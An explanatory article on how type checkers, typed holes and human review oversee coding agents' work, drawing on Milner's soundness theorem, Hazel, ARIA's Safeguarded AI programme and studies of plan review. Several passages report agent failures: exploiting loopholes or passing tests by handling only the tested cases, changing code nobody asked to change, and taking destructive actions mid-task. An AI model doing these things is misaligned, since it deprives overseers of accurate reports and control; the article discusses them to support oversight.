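# Human and AI collaboration in a typed programming environment: how type checks and human review safeguard a coding agent's work

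## Types, type checkers and coding agents

A type is a label for the kind of value that a piece of a program stands for, such as a whole number, some text or a customer's order. In a typed programming language, every expression has a type. Before the code runs, a program called a type checker tests whether the code uses each expression as its type allows. Programmers have used type checkers for half a century to catch their own mistakes. The checkers now also test the work of coding agents, which are language models that read a codebase, edit it, run tools and repeat these steps until the task appears done. An agent can produce edits faster than anyone can read them, and a type checker can reject many faulty ones in seconds without taking up a person's time. But it cannot check whether anyone wanted the edit, so people still review what the agent proposes and decide what to adopt.

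### Reading a type

Here are three lines of Scala, a typed language, from the software of an imaginary shop:

```scala
case class Order(id: String, paidCents: Int)
def refund(order: Order, cents: Int): Int = order.paidCents - cents
val left = refund(Order("A17", 5000), "2000")
```

The first line defines a new type, Order, which bundles an order number (a String, Scala's name for text) with the amount the customer paid in cents (an Int, a whole number). The second defines a function, refund, that calculates how much of the payment the shop keeps after a refund. Everything before the equals sign is the function's signature, which shows that refund takes an Order and an Int and returns an Int. A programmer or an agent needs to read only the signature to call the function with the right types. The third line doesn't match the signature because it passes the text "2000" where a number belongs.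 The Scala compiler, which contains the type checker, does not build the program and reports that it found a String where it required an Int.

Textbooks write the checker's verdicts as judgments of the form Γ ⊢ e : τ. Read aloud, this is "given the assumptions Γ, the expression e has type τ". Γ (a capital gamma) is a list of names with their types, e is any piece of code, τ (tau) is a type, and the sign ⊢ separates what the checker assumes from what it concludes. For the body of refund the judgment is:

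order : Order, cents : Int ⊢ order.paidCents − cents : Int

The checker judges a large expression by combining its judgments of the parts, using a rule for each construct in the language. The rule for calling a function is that if Γ ⊢ f : A → B and Γ ⊢ a : A, then Γ ⊢ f(a) : B. In words, a function from A to B returns a B when given an A. No rule covers a function given something other than an A, so the third line of the example is ill typed, meaning only that the checker can't derive a judgment for it.

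Nobody wrote a type for the name "left" in that line, but the compiler would have inferred Int from the signature if the call had been correct. *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, by the computer scientist Robin Milner (1978), is the classic account of how a checker does this. Milner's example is map, a function that applies another function to every item in a list. The checker gives each unknown type a variable and then collects equations: the items of the list must have the type that the inner function accepts, and the items of the new list must have the type that it returns. Solving the equations gives map the type ((α → β) × α list) → β list, where α and β can be any types. With a list of orders and a function that looks up what each customer paid, α becomes Order, β becomes Int, and the result is a list of whole numbers. Such types, which Milner called polymorphic, let one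 checked function work on many kinds of data.

### What "cannot go wrong" covers

In the same paper, Milner wrote that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", a line programmers still quote. He proved this for a small language called Exp, in two theorems. He gave every Exp program e a mathematical meaning, written ⟦e⟧, and reserved a special value, wrong, for programs that cause a type error when they run. The first theorem is that if e is well typed, then ⟦e⟧ ≠ wrong. The second is that every program the checking algorithm accepts is well typed. Together they imply that code the type checker accepts never has the errors its rules exclude, a property now called soundness.

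Those errors form a narrower class than the slogan suggests. Siek (2017) explains in *Revisiting "well-typed programs cannot go wrong"* that "wrong" means only a type error at run time. Milner's examples are adding an integer to a truth value and trying to apply an integer as if it were a function. If someone mistypes the minus sign in refund as a plus, the function still takes an Order and an Int and returns an Int, so it is well typed even though it makes the shop's accounts wrong.

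Milner's proof covers Exp, a language without assignment, so its programs cannot change a stored value. Milner noted that memory makes the first theorem harder to extend. The check also rejects some useful programs. One such program takes a function and a pair of values and applies the function to both. It could reverse a list of numbers and a list of words without a run-time error, but Milner's system rejects it because the two values must have the same type. The paper's only evidence of practical value is experience with the checker for the language ML. Milner reported that, after nearly two years of use, it "traps a significant proportion of programming errors", but gave no figure.

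The theorem is useful for work with agents because it covers every program in the language, whoever or whatever wrote it. Type checking therefore doesn't require an estimate of how reliable the author is.

### Static, dynamic and gradual typing

Scala checks types statically, before the program runs. Python and JavaScript check them dynamically, which means each value carries its type and the language checks it when an operation needs it. Given the faulty refund call, Python stops with an error at the subtraction, quite possibly while a customer waits. JavaScript converts the text to a number without an error and returns 3000, which happens to be right. If the function had added the two amounts, JavaScript would have returned the text "50002000". Milner complained of the same problem in Lisp, where applying a list operation to the wrong sort of value could later lead the program to add a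 property list to an integer, and the programmer had to trace the mistake back from there.

Gradual typing allows both styles in one program. Programmers give types to some parts and leave the rest with an unknown type, which the checker accepts anywhere. In the versions that theorists study, the language inserts a run-time check wherever a value passes from loosely typed code into strictly typed code, and theorists have proved that when such a check fails, the fault lies in the loosely typed code. TypeScript, the typed dialect of JavaScript, inserts no such checks. Its compiler deletes the types before the program runs, so if a programmer has given the amount from a web form the type "any", text can pass into refund unchecked. Milner's guarantee does not hold for TypeScript as a whole. When an agent reports that its code "type-checks", the strength of that evidence depends on the language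 and its settings.

### Pure code and code with effects

The refund function above is pure, meaning it only computes a value from its inputs, so calling it twice does no harm. A function that sends the money has an effect, which is anything code does besides returning a value, such as writing a file or using the network. Calling that function twice would pay the customer twice.

An ordinary Scala signature does not record a function's effects. A function with the same signature as refund could also email the customer list to a stranger, and the type checker would accept it. Haskell and Lean do record effects, by giving code that interacts with the outside world a separate type called IO. The language designer Erik Meijer warned against reading too much into this type in a 2026 talk, which the conference AI Engineer (2026) summarised. IO marks a computation as having effects, but does not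 show whether those effects are acceptable or reversible.

### The agent's loop and the pull request

A language model only produces text, so to make a coding agent, engineers wrap it in a control program called the harness. The harness sends the model the task, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as those for reading a file, replacing lines or running a command. When the model outputs a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool request or the agent reaches a limit on time or money. For example, an agent whose task is to add a reason code to every refund might open the file that defines `refund`, change the function's signature and run the type checker, which would list all the calls that no longer match in its error messages.

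The agent's actions take effect inside this loop, before it has reported anything. It can delete files or empty an account partway through and then return what AI Engineer's summary calls "a perfectly acceptable sentence", so inspecting the final answer comes too late to prevent the damage. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer connects the risk to tools whose side effects may be irreversible and lists several ways things can go wrong, including a model that exploits a loophole instead of solving the problem.

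When an agent finishes work on a shared codebase, it usually submits a pull request, which is a set of changes on a separate line of development, called a branch, with a description and a request to merge them into the project. Automated checks run on the pull request, normally including the type checker and the tests. People then read the differences between the old and new code, ask for corrections, and either merge the changes or reject them. Until someone merges it, the edit is a proposal, a term for any edit or plan that an agent has written and nobody has yet accepted.

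By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In May 2026 Nora Ammann made a stronger claim in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, writing that agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Her example is more modest, though still striking. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, the model Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Reimplementation is probably a favourable case, since the original program shows what the right answers are, while a shop that wants a new refund policy has no original to compare with. Ammann's main point still holds, which is that the ability to verify software has not kept pace with the ability to produce it.

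### Where the idea of safeguarded collaboration comes from

Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, is one of the larger attempts to close that gap. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has put £59 million behind it. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, centred on a "gatekeeper". This system would hold a formal model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and a specification (a precise statement of what counts as safe there). AI components would propose ways of running the grid and would have to produce machine-checkable guarantees that their proposals met the specification.

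People would need a way to write and inspect those models and specifications with AI help. ARIA's February 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for work on a backend and on human-computer interfaces. The backend would type-check the models and specifications, check proofs, and return counterexamples or informative error messages when verification failed. It would also mediate between people and AI assistants, much as the code editor Cursor does for ordinary programming. The interfaces would be for tasks such as eliciting specifications from the people they affect, writing them with an AI assistant and auditing the result. ARIA intended the tools for energy, transport and healthcare systems, and expressly declined to fund tools for software development in general.

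Cyrus Omar's Future of Programming Lab at the University of Michigan approached the same problem from programming language research. It builds Hazel, an environment that can run unfinished programs. *Live Functional Programming with Typed Holes* (2018) sets out Hazel's central device, the typed hole, which is a gap where the expected type is known, so the rest of the program can still be checked. *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, 2024) sketches Bastion, a system in which agents would have to write their commands as typed programs. In a talk the following May, Omar (2025) described the wider aim as a "live computational commons" in which groups of people, "aided by safely sandboxed AIs", work together through both code and graphical interfaces.

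In July 2025 Andrew Blinn, a doctoral student in the lab, announced a role as co-investigator with Omar on an ARIA grant "to develop a scaffolding platform for safeguarded AI". The grant very likely came from the February call, because "Scaffolding" was then ARIA's name for that call's technical area and work was planned to begin in June. A third-party grant listing gives the project's title as "Safeguarded Collaboration with AI Agents in a Type-Theoretic Computational Environment" and names Thomas Porter, a co-author of Omar's, as a third lead. The title and Porter's role come only from this listing, which has contradictory dates. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of teams, as of June 2026, covers only the theory projects, so it doesn't confirm either detail.

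The programme changed course within months. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November of that year, the programme's then director David Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than the plan assumed. He now expected general models to pick up most of the skills needed to use the programme's tools, so ARIA cancelled an £18 million track for developing specialised AI to use them and spent the money on the tools instead. Dalrymple also argued for having models work against a proof checker instead of a test suite, because the checker is much harder to game. A model can pass tests by handling only the cases they try, whereas a proof has to hold for all cases. An ordinary type checker has the same advantage, though only for the weaker properties that ordinary types express.

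Ammann has since taken over as director. Under the thesis of May 2026, the programme no longer relies on early international agreement about gatekeepers and focuses first on cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight projects sharing £22 million. ARIA left the contracts and objectives of the existing tooling teams unchanged, which should include Michigan's. The company HASH leads the continuing interface work, now called Interaction Paradigms. In *Safeguarded AI*, HASH's chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), describes part of the task as studying how people and agents collaborate on writing and auditing formal models and specifications. Ammann expects that part to matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs, because people will then have to trust mainly the specifications and the assumptions around them, which somebody has to read carefully.

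## Dividing the work between the person, the agent and the type checker

Changing a program involves five decisions: what the goal is, which types and signatures to use, how to write the function bodies, whether an agreed type may change, and whether to accept the result. A team can give each decision to a person or an agent, but not to the type checker, which only checks the resulting code.

### The refund function

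Suppose the shop wants a new refund function for its website. A programmer there writes these lines and leaves the rest to an agent:

```scala
case class Amount(cents: Int)
case class Order(id: String, paid: Amount)
case class Receipt(orderId: String, refunded: Amount)

def refund(order: Order, amount: Amount): Receipt = ???
```

Amount gives money a type of its own, so the checker rejects a call that passes some other whole number, such as a count of returned items. The three question marks are Scala's placeholder for a body that nobody has written yet. Like Hazel's typed holes, they let the checker test the rest of the code, including calls to refund, although running the function would stop with an error. The agent's job is to replace the question marks, and it might write this:

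```scala
def refund(order: Order, amount: Amount): Receipt =
  Receipt(order.id, amount)
```

The checker accepts the body because it returns a Receipt. But if a customer who paid 5,000 cents asks for 9,000, the function issues a receipt for 9,000. The programmer never said what should happen in that case, so the agent's code determined the result.

### Who makes each decision

The missing rule about oversized refunds is part of the goal, which programmers are reluctant to leave to an agent. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers working with agents and surveyed 99 more for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Fifteen respondents called agents unsuitable for business logic or work that needs domain knowledge, two called them suitable, and nobody thought an agent could replace human decision-making. One reason is that the relevant facts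 may not be written down. One of the ten software practitioners interviewed by Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) for *WAYPOINT* described constraints that existed only "in someone's head".

An agent can still help by asking questions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks the programmer yes-or-no design questions and keeps the answers in an editable list. For the shop, it might ask whether `refund` should refuse an amount larger than the payment. Fourteen programmers did one task with Aporia and another with the coding agent Claude Code, both running the same model. They made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia, though not all of them were carefully considered, since one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

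In *Skeleton Coding*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) argue that letting the agent choose the types and signatures can make the person's job much harder, because the number of tests needed to pin down a program depends on its structure. They call the data types, module boundaries and signatures, without the bodies, a skeleton. One of their theorems constructs, for any whole number d ≥ 1, two skeletons for the same target function, each of which leaves 2^d possible programs. With the first, a test eliminates at most one wrong program, so it takes 2^d − 1 tests to be more than 50% sure of having the right one. With the second, each test eliminates half of the wrong programs, so d tests are enough. For d = 20, the first skeleton needs 1,048,575 tests and the second needs 20. Real programs may be nothing like this constructed pair. There is also a reasonable case for having people specify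 only what a program does and leaving the how to the machine, but the theorem shows that nobody can tell whether a set of tests is sufficient without knowing the program's structure.

Golatkar and colleagues also derived different kinds of description from working programs and had agents rebuild the programs from the descriptions alone. Across four models and three benchmarks, agents with the best skeletons failed 21.0% of the hidden tests, compared with 40.7% for agents with the best descriptions of behaviour. Skeletons written as code also beat design documents in prose. With a detailed skeleton, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna came within about 5 to 8 percentage points of the best results from the larger model in the same family, at a fifteenth of the cost or less. However, the skeletons came from finished programs, so they contained part of the answer. A programmer inventing types for a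 new refund policy has no finished program to copy from, so the gain would probably be smaller. Overly detailed contracts lowered the pass rate, especially for smaller models.

These results favour having a person settle the types, though an agent can draft them. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 13 developers called agents suitable for high-level design and 23 called them unsuitable, but many liked them as brainstorming partners. One developer the researchers observed wrote a three-step prompt and told the agent to do only the first step, which added a field to two data types. This let the developer check the types before any other code depended on them.

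Writing function bodies is the easiest part to delegate. In the same survey, 28 respondents found agents suitable for following well-defined plans and two did not. For complex tasks, three found them suitable and 16 did not. A mistake inside one body is also usually easy to repair, because callers depend only on the function's signature.

The hardest case is a change to a type that people have already agreed on. An agent working on `refund` might notice that there is no sensible receipt for an oversized request and change the return type to `Option[Receipt]`, meaning a receipt or nothing. This may well be the better design, but if the agent also updates every caller in the same edit, the type checker will accept the change, because it tests whether the code is consistent and has no record of what people agreed on. It also doesn't check callers outside the codebase, such as an accountant's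 software.

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agents and people made edits to Python projects that could break code relying on an existing interface. Overall, agents made such edits in 3.45% of changed files and people in 7.40%. But agents made them more often than people when refactoring, which is reorganising code without meaning to change what it does (6.72% against 4.36%), and in routine upkeep (9.35% against 4.95%). An agent told to tidy up code therefore needs closer watching for breaking changes than one told to add a feature, at least in Python, where no compiler forces callers to match a changed interface.

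A written instruction not to change the agreed types is a weak safeguard. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) notes that agents' pull requests still need substantial human revision because agents fail to follow project conventions. It is safer to keep the agreed types and signatures in a file the agent cannot write to, or to have the environment flag any change to them for a person to review. The agent can then propose `Option[Receipt]`, and the programmer decides whether to accept it.

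A person still decides whether to accept the result, mainly because a person is responsible for it. One respondent to Huang and colleagues' survey reviewed all agent-written code independently for that reason. Agents can do much of the checking beforehand. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers hand review to agents more than any other supervisory task, but keep points where a person makes the judgment. Some developers still review the work themselves after several rounds of agent review, because people and agents catch different errors.

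### Approving the plan, the interface or the finished edit

Developers begin overseeing agents as early as configuration and planning and continue through verification, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Along the way, a person can approve the agent's plan, the types and signatures it must respect, or the code it has written.

| What the person approves | What there is to read for `refund` | Main cost | What the person can miss |
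|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A page or so of prose about files and steps | Several minutes per task, more with revisions | Decisions buried in the prose, and later departures from it |
| Interface | Three types and one signature | Design skill, more than reading time | Anything inside the body, such as the missing refund limit |
| Finished edit | Every changed line | The most reading | Harm done while the agent was working |

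The best measurements concern how developers review an agent's plans. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan two features for an open-source bookmark manager. Each developer used the plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for one feature and a tool called Waypoint for the other. Waypoint lists assumptions and decisions as separate items that the developer can comment on or reject. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 8.2 minutes in plan mode and 18.0 minutes in Waypoint. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plans, but they did no better with Waypoint on a short quiz about the plan and the codebase.

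The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human help, and traced 51 commitments that the developers had added during review. The agents kept 42 of them: 31 of 33 from the Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 from plan mode. In one failure, a developer had asked for a shared module to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one. The agent created the module but used it in only one place, and added separate filters across 34 files. *From Plan to Action* (2026), a large study of whether agents follow the plans they receive, found that compliance fell by 13% on average on a harder benchmark.

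Approving a plan also does little good if the reader doesn't notice the decisions in it. In a March talk, *co-active ai-assisted programming*, Polikarpova (2026) showed a session in which the user said "Looks legit, go for it!" to approve a plan for moving data to a cloud database. The resulting code contained needlessly expensive queries. Kasibatla and colleagues asked participants to describe the rules their programs now enforced, without access to the code. When participants had used Claude Code's plans, 12.1% of the rules they described did not match the program, compared with 4.7% when they had used Aporia. One participant believed that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open every submitted paper.

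An interface is shorter than a plan and constrains the code more tightly. Once the programmer has approved the signature of refund, the type checker checks every later version of the body against it, whereas nothing comparable checks code against a prose plan. But a signature covers only types, so it does not prevent the oversized refund. A specification could, but it would take more work to write.

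A reviewer needs the finished edit to see what the code does, but even a careful reading won't show what the agent did while producing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Such an action might be a command that deletes data, which would not appear in the edit.

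For a function as small as refund, it makes sense to skip the plan, approve the interface, and then approve the edit. Plans seem worth the time when a change crosses many files or when the agent might have misunderstood the request. Several of Felder and colleagues' participants made roughly the same distinction, and one said they would use Waypoint for a new feature but ordinary plan mode for a small bug fix.

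### How developers steer agents in practice

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed field study of this division of work, dates from early 2025. The researchers watched 19 developers at Microsoft, their own employer, try to resolve 33 open issues in repositories the developers had already contributed to. In sessions of about an hour, the developers thought aloud while using the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most had never used such an agent. They dropped four issues for unrelated reasons and solved 16 of the other 29, where "solved" means they were satisfied with the patch.

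Developers who split an issue into parts and checked each part before asking for the next succeeded on 83% of issues, compared with 38% for those who gave the agent the entire issue at once. The incremental approach took more prompts, 11.0 per issue compared with 7.0. Developers also seemed to do better when they contributed their own knowledge or code. They solved 14 of 22 issues when they told the agent things about the code or its conventions that the issue didn't mention, and two of seven when they didn't. They solved 11 of the 14 issues for which they wrote some code themselves and five of the other 15. Testing by hand made no visible difference to whether they solved an issue.

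These numbers are small, and the developers chose their own strategies, so the incremental group may have had more suitable issues or known the code better. The study does not show whether typed languages help, as developers succeeded on five of eight TypeScript issues and four of nine Python issues. Another reason to protect agreed types is that the agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that did not ask for a code change.

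*The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, a Thoughtworks memo from March 2025, describes similar trouble with large steps. During one migration, the agent tried to convert every part of a user interface at once instead of getting one part working first. Models have improved greatly since then, so handing over a clearly written task all at once probably causes fewer problems now. Knowledge that exists only in developers' heads should stay valuable for longer, because even a better model has no access to it.

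*AI-assisted programming for spmd_types*, by Edward Yang (ezyang), is a more recent account, from March 2026. The project is itself a type checker for PyTorch programs that spread machine-learning work over many processors. Yang wrote it entirely with AI and takes the same responsibility for it as for handwritten code. The method has demanding prerequisites. Yang could have written the code unaided, can hold the whole design in mind, and wrote the first draft of the design document by hand.

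The work then goes in a loop. If the feature is unclear, Yang first asks for a plan and checks that the model's intent matches Yang's own, which is quick because a plan is shorter than the code. The agent then writes the change while Yang checks on it regularly and, if it gets stuck, works out why. After the agent commits the change, Yang reads every line and sends back anything surprising as a question or a correction. This reading needs undivided attention and is the bottleneck. Yang then submits the change, clears the agent's context and starts on the next one.

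### Whether people should read less

If reading is the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to read less. "Vibe coding" takes this furthest, with the programmer trusting the agent instead of carefully reviewing its code. The case for it has become stronger. In Felder and colleagues' experiment, agents also implemented the two features 16 times without any plan, and those runs passed every test of the required behaviour, just as the 32 planned runs did. By that measure, the minutes people spent on plans made no difference. Yang concedes part of the argument, writing that it is "immaterial" whether a person fully understands a given function's body. A bug there is easy to fix, and the best models arguably make fewer small mistakes than people. Public interfaces, architecture and module boundaries are harder to fix later, so a person most needs to evaluate those.

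A program can pass its tests even when the work is unfinished or the person misunderstands what the program does. One of Felder and colleagues' planned runs passed all its tests although the agent had stopped after the server code and left out the web and mobile changes. That code failed type checking, so a typed environment would have flagged the problem without anyone reading the code. But no checker would have corrected the participants in Kasibatla and colleagues' study who misdescribed their own access rules. Yang says "You can't offload understanding to an AI" and still reads every line for this reason.

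The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a typed environment lets people read some code closely and skim the rest. They can skim many function bodies if they have approved the signatures and the signatures haven't changed since. They should read closely wherever the types leave an important choice open, as they do in refund. Wu and colleagues found, however, that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of task, which suggests that personal habit has more influence than the risk of the task.

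## Telling the agent what type of code is wanted

An agent writing the body of `refund` needs the definitions of Order and Receipt, which in a real codebase are often in other files. If the agent sees only the signature, it has to guess what those types contain. It might write `order.total`, a plausible field name, even though Order has no such field. The type checker would reject the guess, but giving the agent the definitions beforehand avoids the failed attempt. The University of Michigan lab that builds Hazel has developed a way to supply the definitions automatically, starting from the gap where the new code will go.

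### Typed holes in Hazel

Most programming languages define meaning only for complete programs. Omar, Blinn and Moon (2024), in *Totally Live Programming with Hazel*, call the consequence the gap problem. When a programmer has typed `2 +` but not yet the second number, the program has a syntax error, and the editor may lose its type information until the programmer fixes the error. A type error such as `2 + true` can have the same effect. Losing this information matters because people mostly want help with unfinished code.

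Hazel closes the gap by inserting holes. After `2 +` it places an empty hole where the second number belongs. In `2 + true` it puts a hole around `true`, which marks the error and lets the checker check the rest of the program. Hazel can therefore type-check the program in every editor state, and can run it as far as the holes allow. *Total Type Error Localization and Recovery with Holes* (2024) supplies the theory behind the marked errors, a small formal language called the marked lambda calculus.

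To find the type that a hole needs, Hazel splits the judgment Γ ⊢ e : τ in two. Γ ⊢ e ⇒ τ means that the checker works out the type τ from the expression e itself. Γ ⊢ e ⇐ τ means that the surrounding code demands τ and the checker tests e against it. The rule for calling a function becomes:

if Γ ⊢ f ⇒ A → B and Γ ⊢ a ⇐ A, then Γ ⊢ f(a) ⇒ B

Suppose someone has typed `refund(order,` and stopped. The signature of `refund` requires an Amount as its second argument, so Hazel can report that type before the argument is written. The missing argument is a hole, which gets the unknown type from gradual typing, so the check passes. In `2 + true`, by contrast, `true` has the type Bool where an Int is required. Hazel marks the error and then, as *Decomposable Type Highlighting for Bidirectional Type and Cast System* (2026) explains, can treat it as another hole of unknown type.

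Editors that rule out malformed code have a reputation for being awkward. A user of JetBrains MPS, an earlier editor of this kind, told the lab that it felt like "solving tree-manipulating puzzles". Hazel lets people type much as they would in a text editor and inserts the holes around what they type. Omar and colleagues report that people were about as productive with it as with plain text, and that more than 200 students completed programming tasks lasting one to three hours after a five-minute tutorial.

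Other languages offer parts of this. Haskell's main compiler, GHC, accepts an underscore as a hole, and its error message gives the expected type and lists names in scope that might fit, as GHC's *Typed Holes* documents. Scala's `???` fits anywhere, but the compiler doesn't report which type it expected there. TypeScript has no holes, though programmers can imitate one by calling a dummy function that could return any type and using the editor to see the inferred type.

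### From the hole to the prompt

In *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*, Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024) used the information around a hole to write a language model's prompt. Their tool gets this information from Hazel's language server, the program that provides an editor with types, definitions and errors. They call the method static retrieval because it uses only what the server can determine without running the program.

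The refund function illustrates the method, with Scala's case classes in place of Hazel's types. The language server first finds the type expected at the hole, which is (Order, Amount) → Receipt if the hole stands for the whole function.

Next, the server looks up the definitions of Order, Amount and Receipt, the types mentioned in the expected type. It then looks up any types that those definitions mention, and so on until only base types such as String and Int remain. For `refund` the search ends quickly, because an Order contains a String and an Amount, and an Amount contains an Int. In the paper's running example, an app for painting with emoji, the server starts from two type names and finds six definitions. Blinn and colleagues stress that these definitions are necessarily relevant, since any correct code for the hole must conform to them.

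The server then looks for existing functions that could help. It first lists target types:

- the expected type itself, (Order, Amount) → Receipt
- the type that the function returns, Receipt
- the parts of a Receipt, which are a String and an Amount

It drops String from the list because so many functions return text that the type does little to narrow down which ones matter. It then searches everything in scope for values of a target type, functions that return one, and compound values that contain one. Suppose the shop's code has a function `alreadyRefunded` that takes an Order and returns an Amount, and another, `smaller`, that returns the smaller of two Amounts. The search finds both, but not `emailCustomer`, which returns nothing.

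Each candidate starts with a score of 1.0, which the server lowers if part of the candidate's type is unknown. A list of unknown items, for example, scores 0.5. Ties are ordered by how close each candidate's definition is to the hole, and the first ten candidates go into the prompt. In fully typed code every score is 1.0, so the ranking depends only on closeness. The researchers describe this scheme as a proof of concept.

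The resulting prompt for `refund` would look roughly like this:

```scala
// Expected type: (Order, Amount) => Receipt
case class Amount(cents: Int)
case class Order(id: String, paid: Amount)
case class Receipt(orderId: String, refunded: Amount)

// Consider using these functions relevant to the expected type:
def alreadyRefunded(order: Order): Amount
def smaller(a: Amount, b: Amount): Amount

// Refund part of an order
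def refund(order: Order, amount: Amount): Receipt = ???
```

The prompt presented the definitions as ordinary source code because models then replied in code more reliably. It left out the bodies of the helper functions. An early version had "..." in place of each body, and models sometimes copied the dots instead of writing a full answer. Since models had seen very little Hazel, the prompt opened with a short introduction to the language, including examples and a list of differences from similar languages.

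The tool puts the model's code into the hole and uses the language server to check for errors. It sends any errors back to the model for correction, at most twice. With the prompt above, a model could reasonably write `Receipt(order.id, smaller(amount, order.paid))`, which caps an oversized refund at what the customer paid, though the shop might prefer to refuse such a refund.

### ChatLSP

Editors and language servers communicate through the Language Server Protocol (LSP), a standard that Microsoft introduced so that each language needs only one server for many editors. Its requests suit a person at a screen, such as showing a type when the mouse hovers over a name. When Blinn and colleagues tried their method in TypeScript, they found no direct way to get even a complete list of the names in scope. They therefore proposed ChatLSP, an extension with five methods:

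| Method | What the language server returns | For `refund` in Scala |
|---|---|---|
| `aiTutorial` | An introduction to the language, for models that have seen little of it | Just the name of the language |
| `expectedType` | The type that the code at the cursor should have | (Order, Amount) → Receipt |
| `retrieveRelevantTypes` | Type definitions that may matter there | The three case classes |
| `retrieveRelevantHeaders` | Names and types of functions that may help | `alreadyRefunded` and `smaller` |
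| `errorReport` | Errors to send back to the model, if any | "`total` is not a member of Order" |

They expected the extension to be easy to build for Haskell, where GHC already reports most of this information. The Future of Programming Lab still listed ChatLSP among the projects on its page in late 2026.

### The 2024 experiment

To measure the effect, Blinn and colleagues wrote MVUBench, a benchmark of five small web applications: a to-do list, a room-booking system, an emoji painter, a playlist manager and a password-strength checker. They wrote all five from scratch so that no model could have memorised the answers. In each, the model had to write the `update` function, which takes the application's current state and a user's action and returns the new state. The model was given the function's signature and a one-line comment. Between 10 and 15 tests per application then checked the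 result.

The researchers switched three things on or off: type definitions, helper signatures (which they call headers) and error rounds. This gave eight configurations, and they ran each one 20 times on each application. They also tried two other ways of supplying context. One put all of the application's code into the prompt. The other was vector retrieval, a common technique that turns pieces of text into lists of numbers, so that a program can find the pieces most similar to a query. Blinn and colleagues report these average percentages of tests passed with GPT-4, then one of the strongest models:

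| Context added to the prompt | Hazel, first reply | Hazel, with error rounds | TypeScript, first reply | TypeScript, with error rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper signatures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Type definitions | 12 | 34 | 53 | 63 |
| Types and helper signatures | 48 | 76 | 73 | 80 |
| Vector retrieval | 10 | 18 | 15 | 23 |
| All application code | 54 | 79 | 70 | 76 |

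Type definitions mattered most. Without them, GPT-4 invented plausible types, and neither helper signatures nor error messages could fix code built on those types. Once the model had the definitions, the researchers report, adding helper signatures raised the share of tests passed about threefold in Hazel and 1.5-fold in TypeScript, though the TypeScript figures in the table work out closer to 1.3. Error rounds multiplied the share by about 2 in Hazel and 1.2 in TypeScript. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4's greater familiarity with TypeScript, which let it write missing helper logic itself and make fewer syntax errors that needed correcting.

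Better context also reduced the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that GPT-4 used. With error rounds on, it averaged 5,757 tokens per Hazel task when it had only type definitions. Adding the helper signatures lengthened the prompt but cut the average total to 3,593, presumably because more first replies were correct.

The researchers ran the same tasks, without error rounds, on StarCoder2-15B, an open model small enough for a powerful desktop computer. It passed 1% of the Hazel tests with no context, 15% with types and 23% with types and helpers. In TypeScript the figures were 1%, 17% and 42%. But helper signatures made it worse on two Hazel applications, because it used functions that had a suitable type but were unrelated to the task.

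Vector retrieval did badly because it could not distinguish between types with the same name. The researchers combined the five applications and Hazel's standard library into a codebase of about 1,000 lines, cut it into 150-character chunks and retrieved the six most similar to the unfinished function. Every application has types called Model and Action. One chunk from the to-do list contained "Model" twice and "Action" once, so the search returned it for all five tasks, and GPT-4 often started writing a to-do list. With vector retrieval and error rounds, GPT-4 passed 67% of the tests for the to-do list and none for room booking. Static retrieval avoids this problem because the language server uses the language's rules to determine which Model a name refers to.

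The researchers acknowledge that this single chunk accounts for much of the gap and that they used only the simplest form of vector retrieval. But they easily created similar accidents when they split the code in other ways. They list several other limits. The gain from helper signatures depends on someone having already written useful helpers. Starting from a bare signature exaggerates the benefit of adding context, because real files often contain relevant code near the cursor. In TypeScript they had to pick the helper signatures by hand to imitate Hazel's server. The applications were also very small. Static retrieval supplied an average of 890 characters when all the code came to only 1,370, so the experiment can't show whether static retrieval is better than sending everything.

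### Agents that query language servers themselves

GPT-4 and StarCoder2 are long obsolete, and so is the set-up in which a tool writes one prompt and the model replies with one piece of code. A current agent can search the codebase and open the file that defines `Order`. Many agents can also query a language server. Anthropic's documentation describes plugins for Claude Code that have a language server analyse the code after every edit the agent makes. GitHub added language servers to its terminal agent, Copilot CLI, which previously unpacked compiled Java libraries and searched their contents to work out a function's signature. According to GitHub's documentation, if a user asks where `handlePayment` is defined, the agent itself chooses the "go to definition" request.

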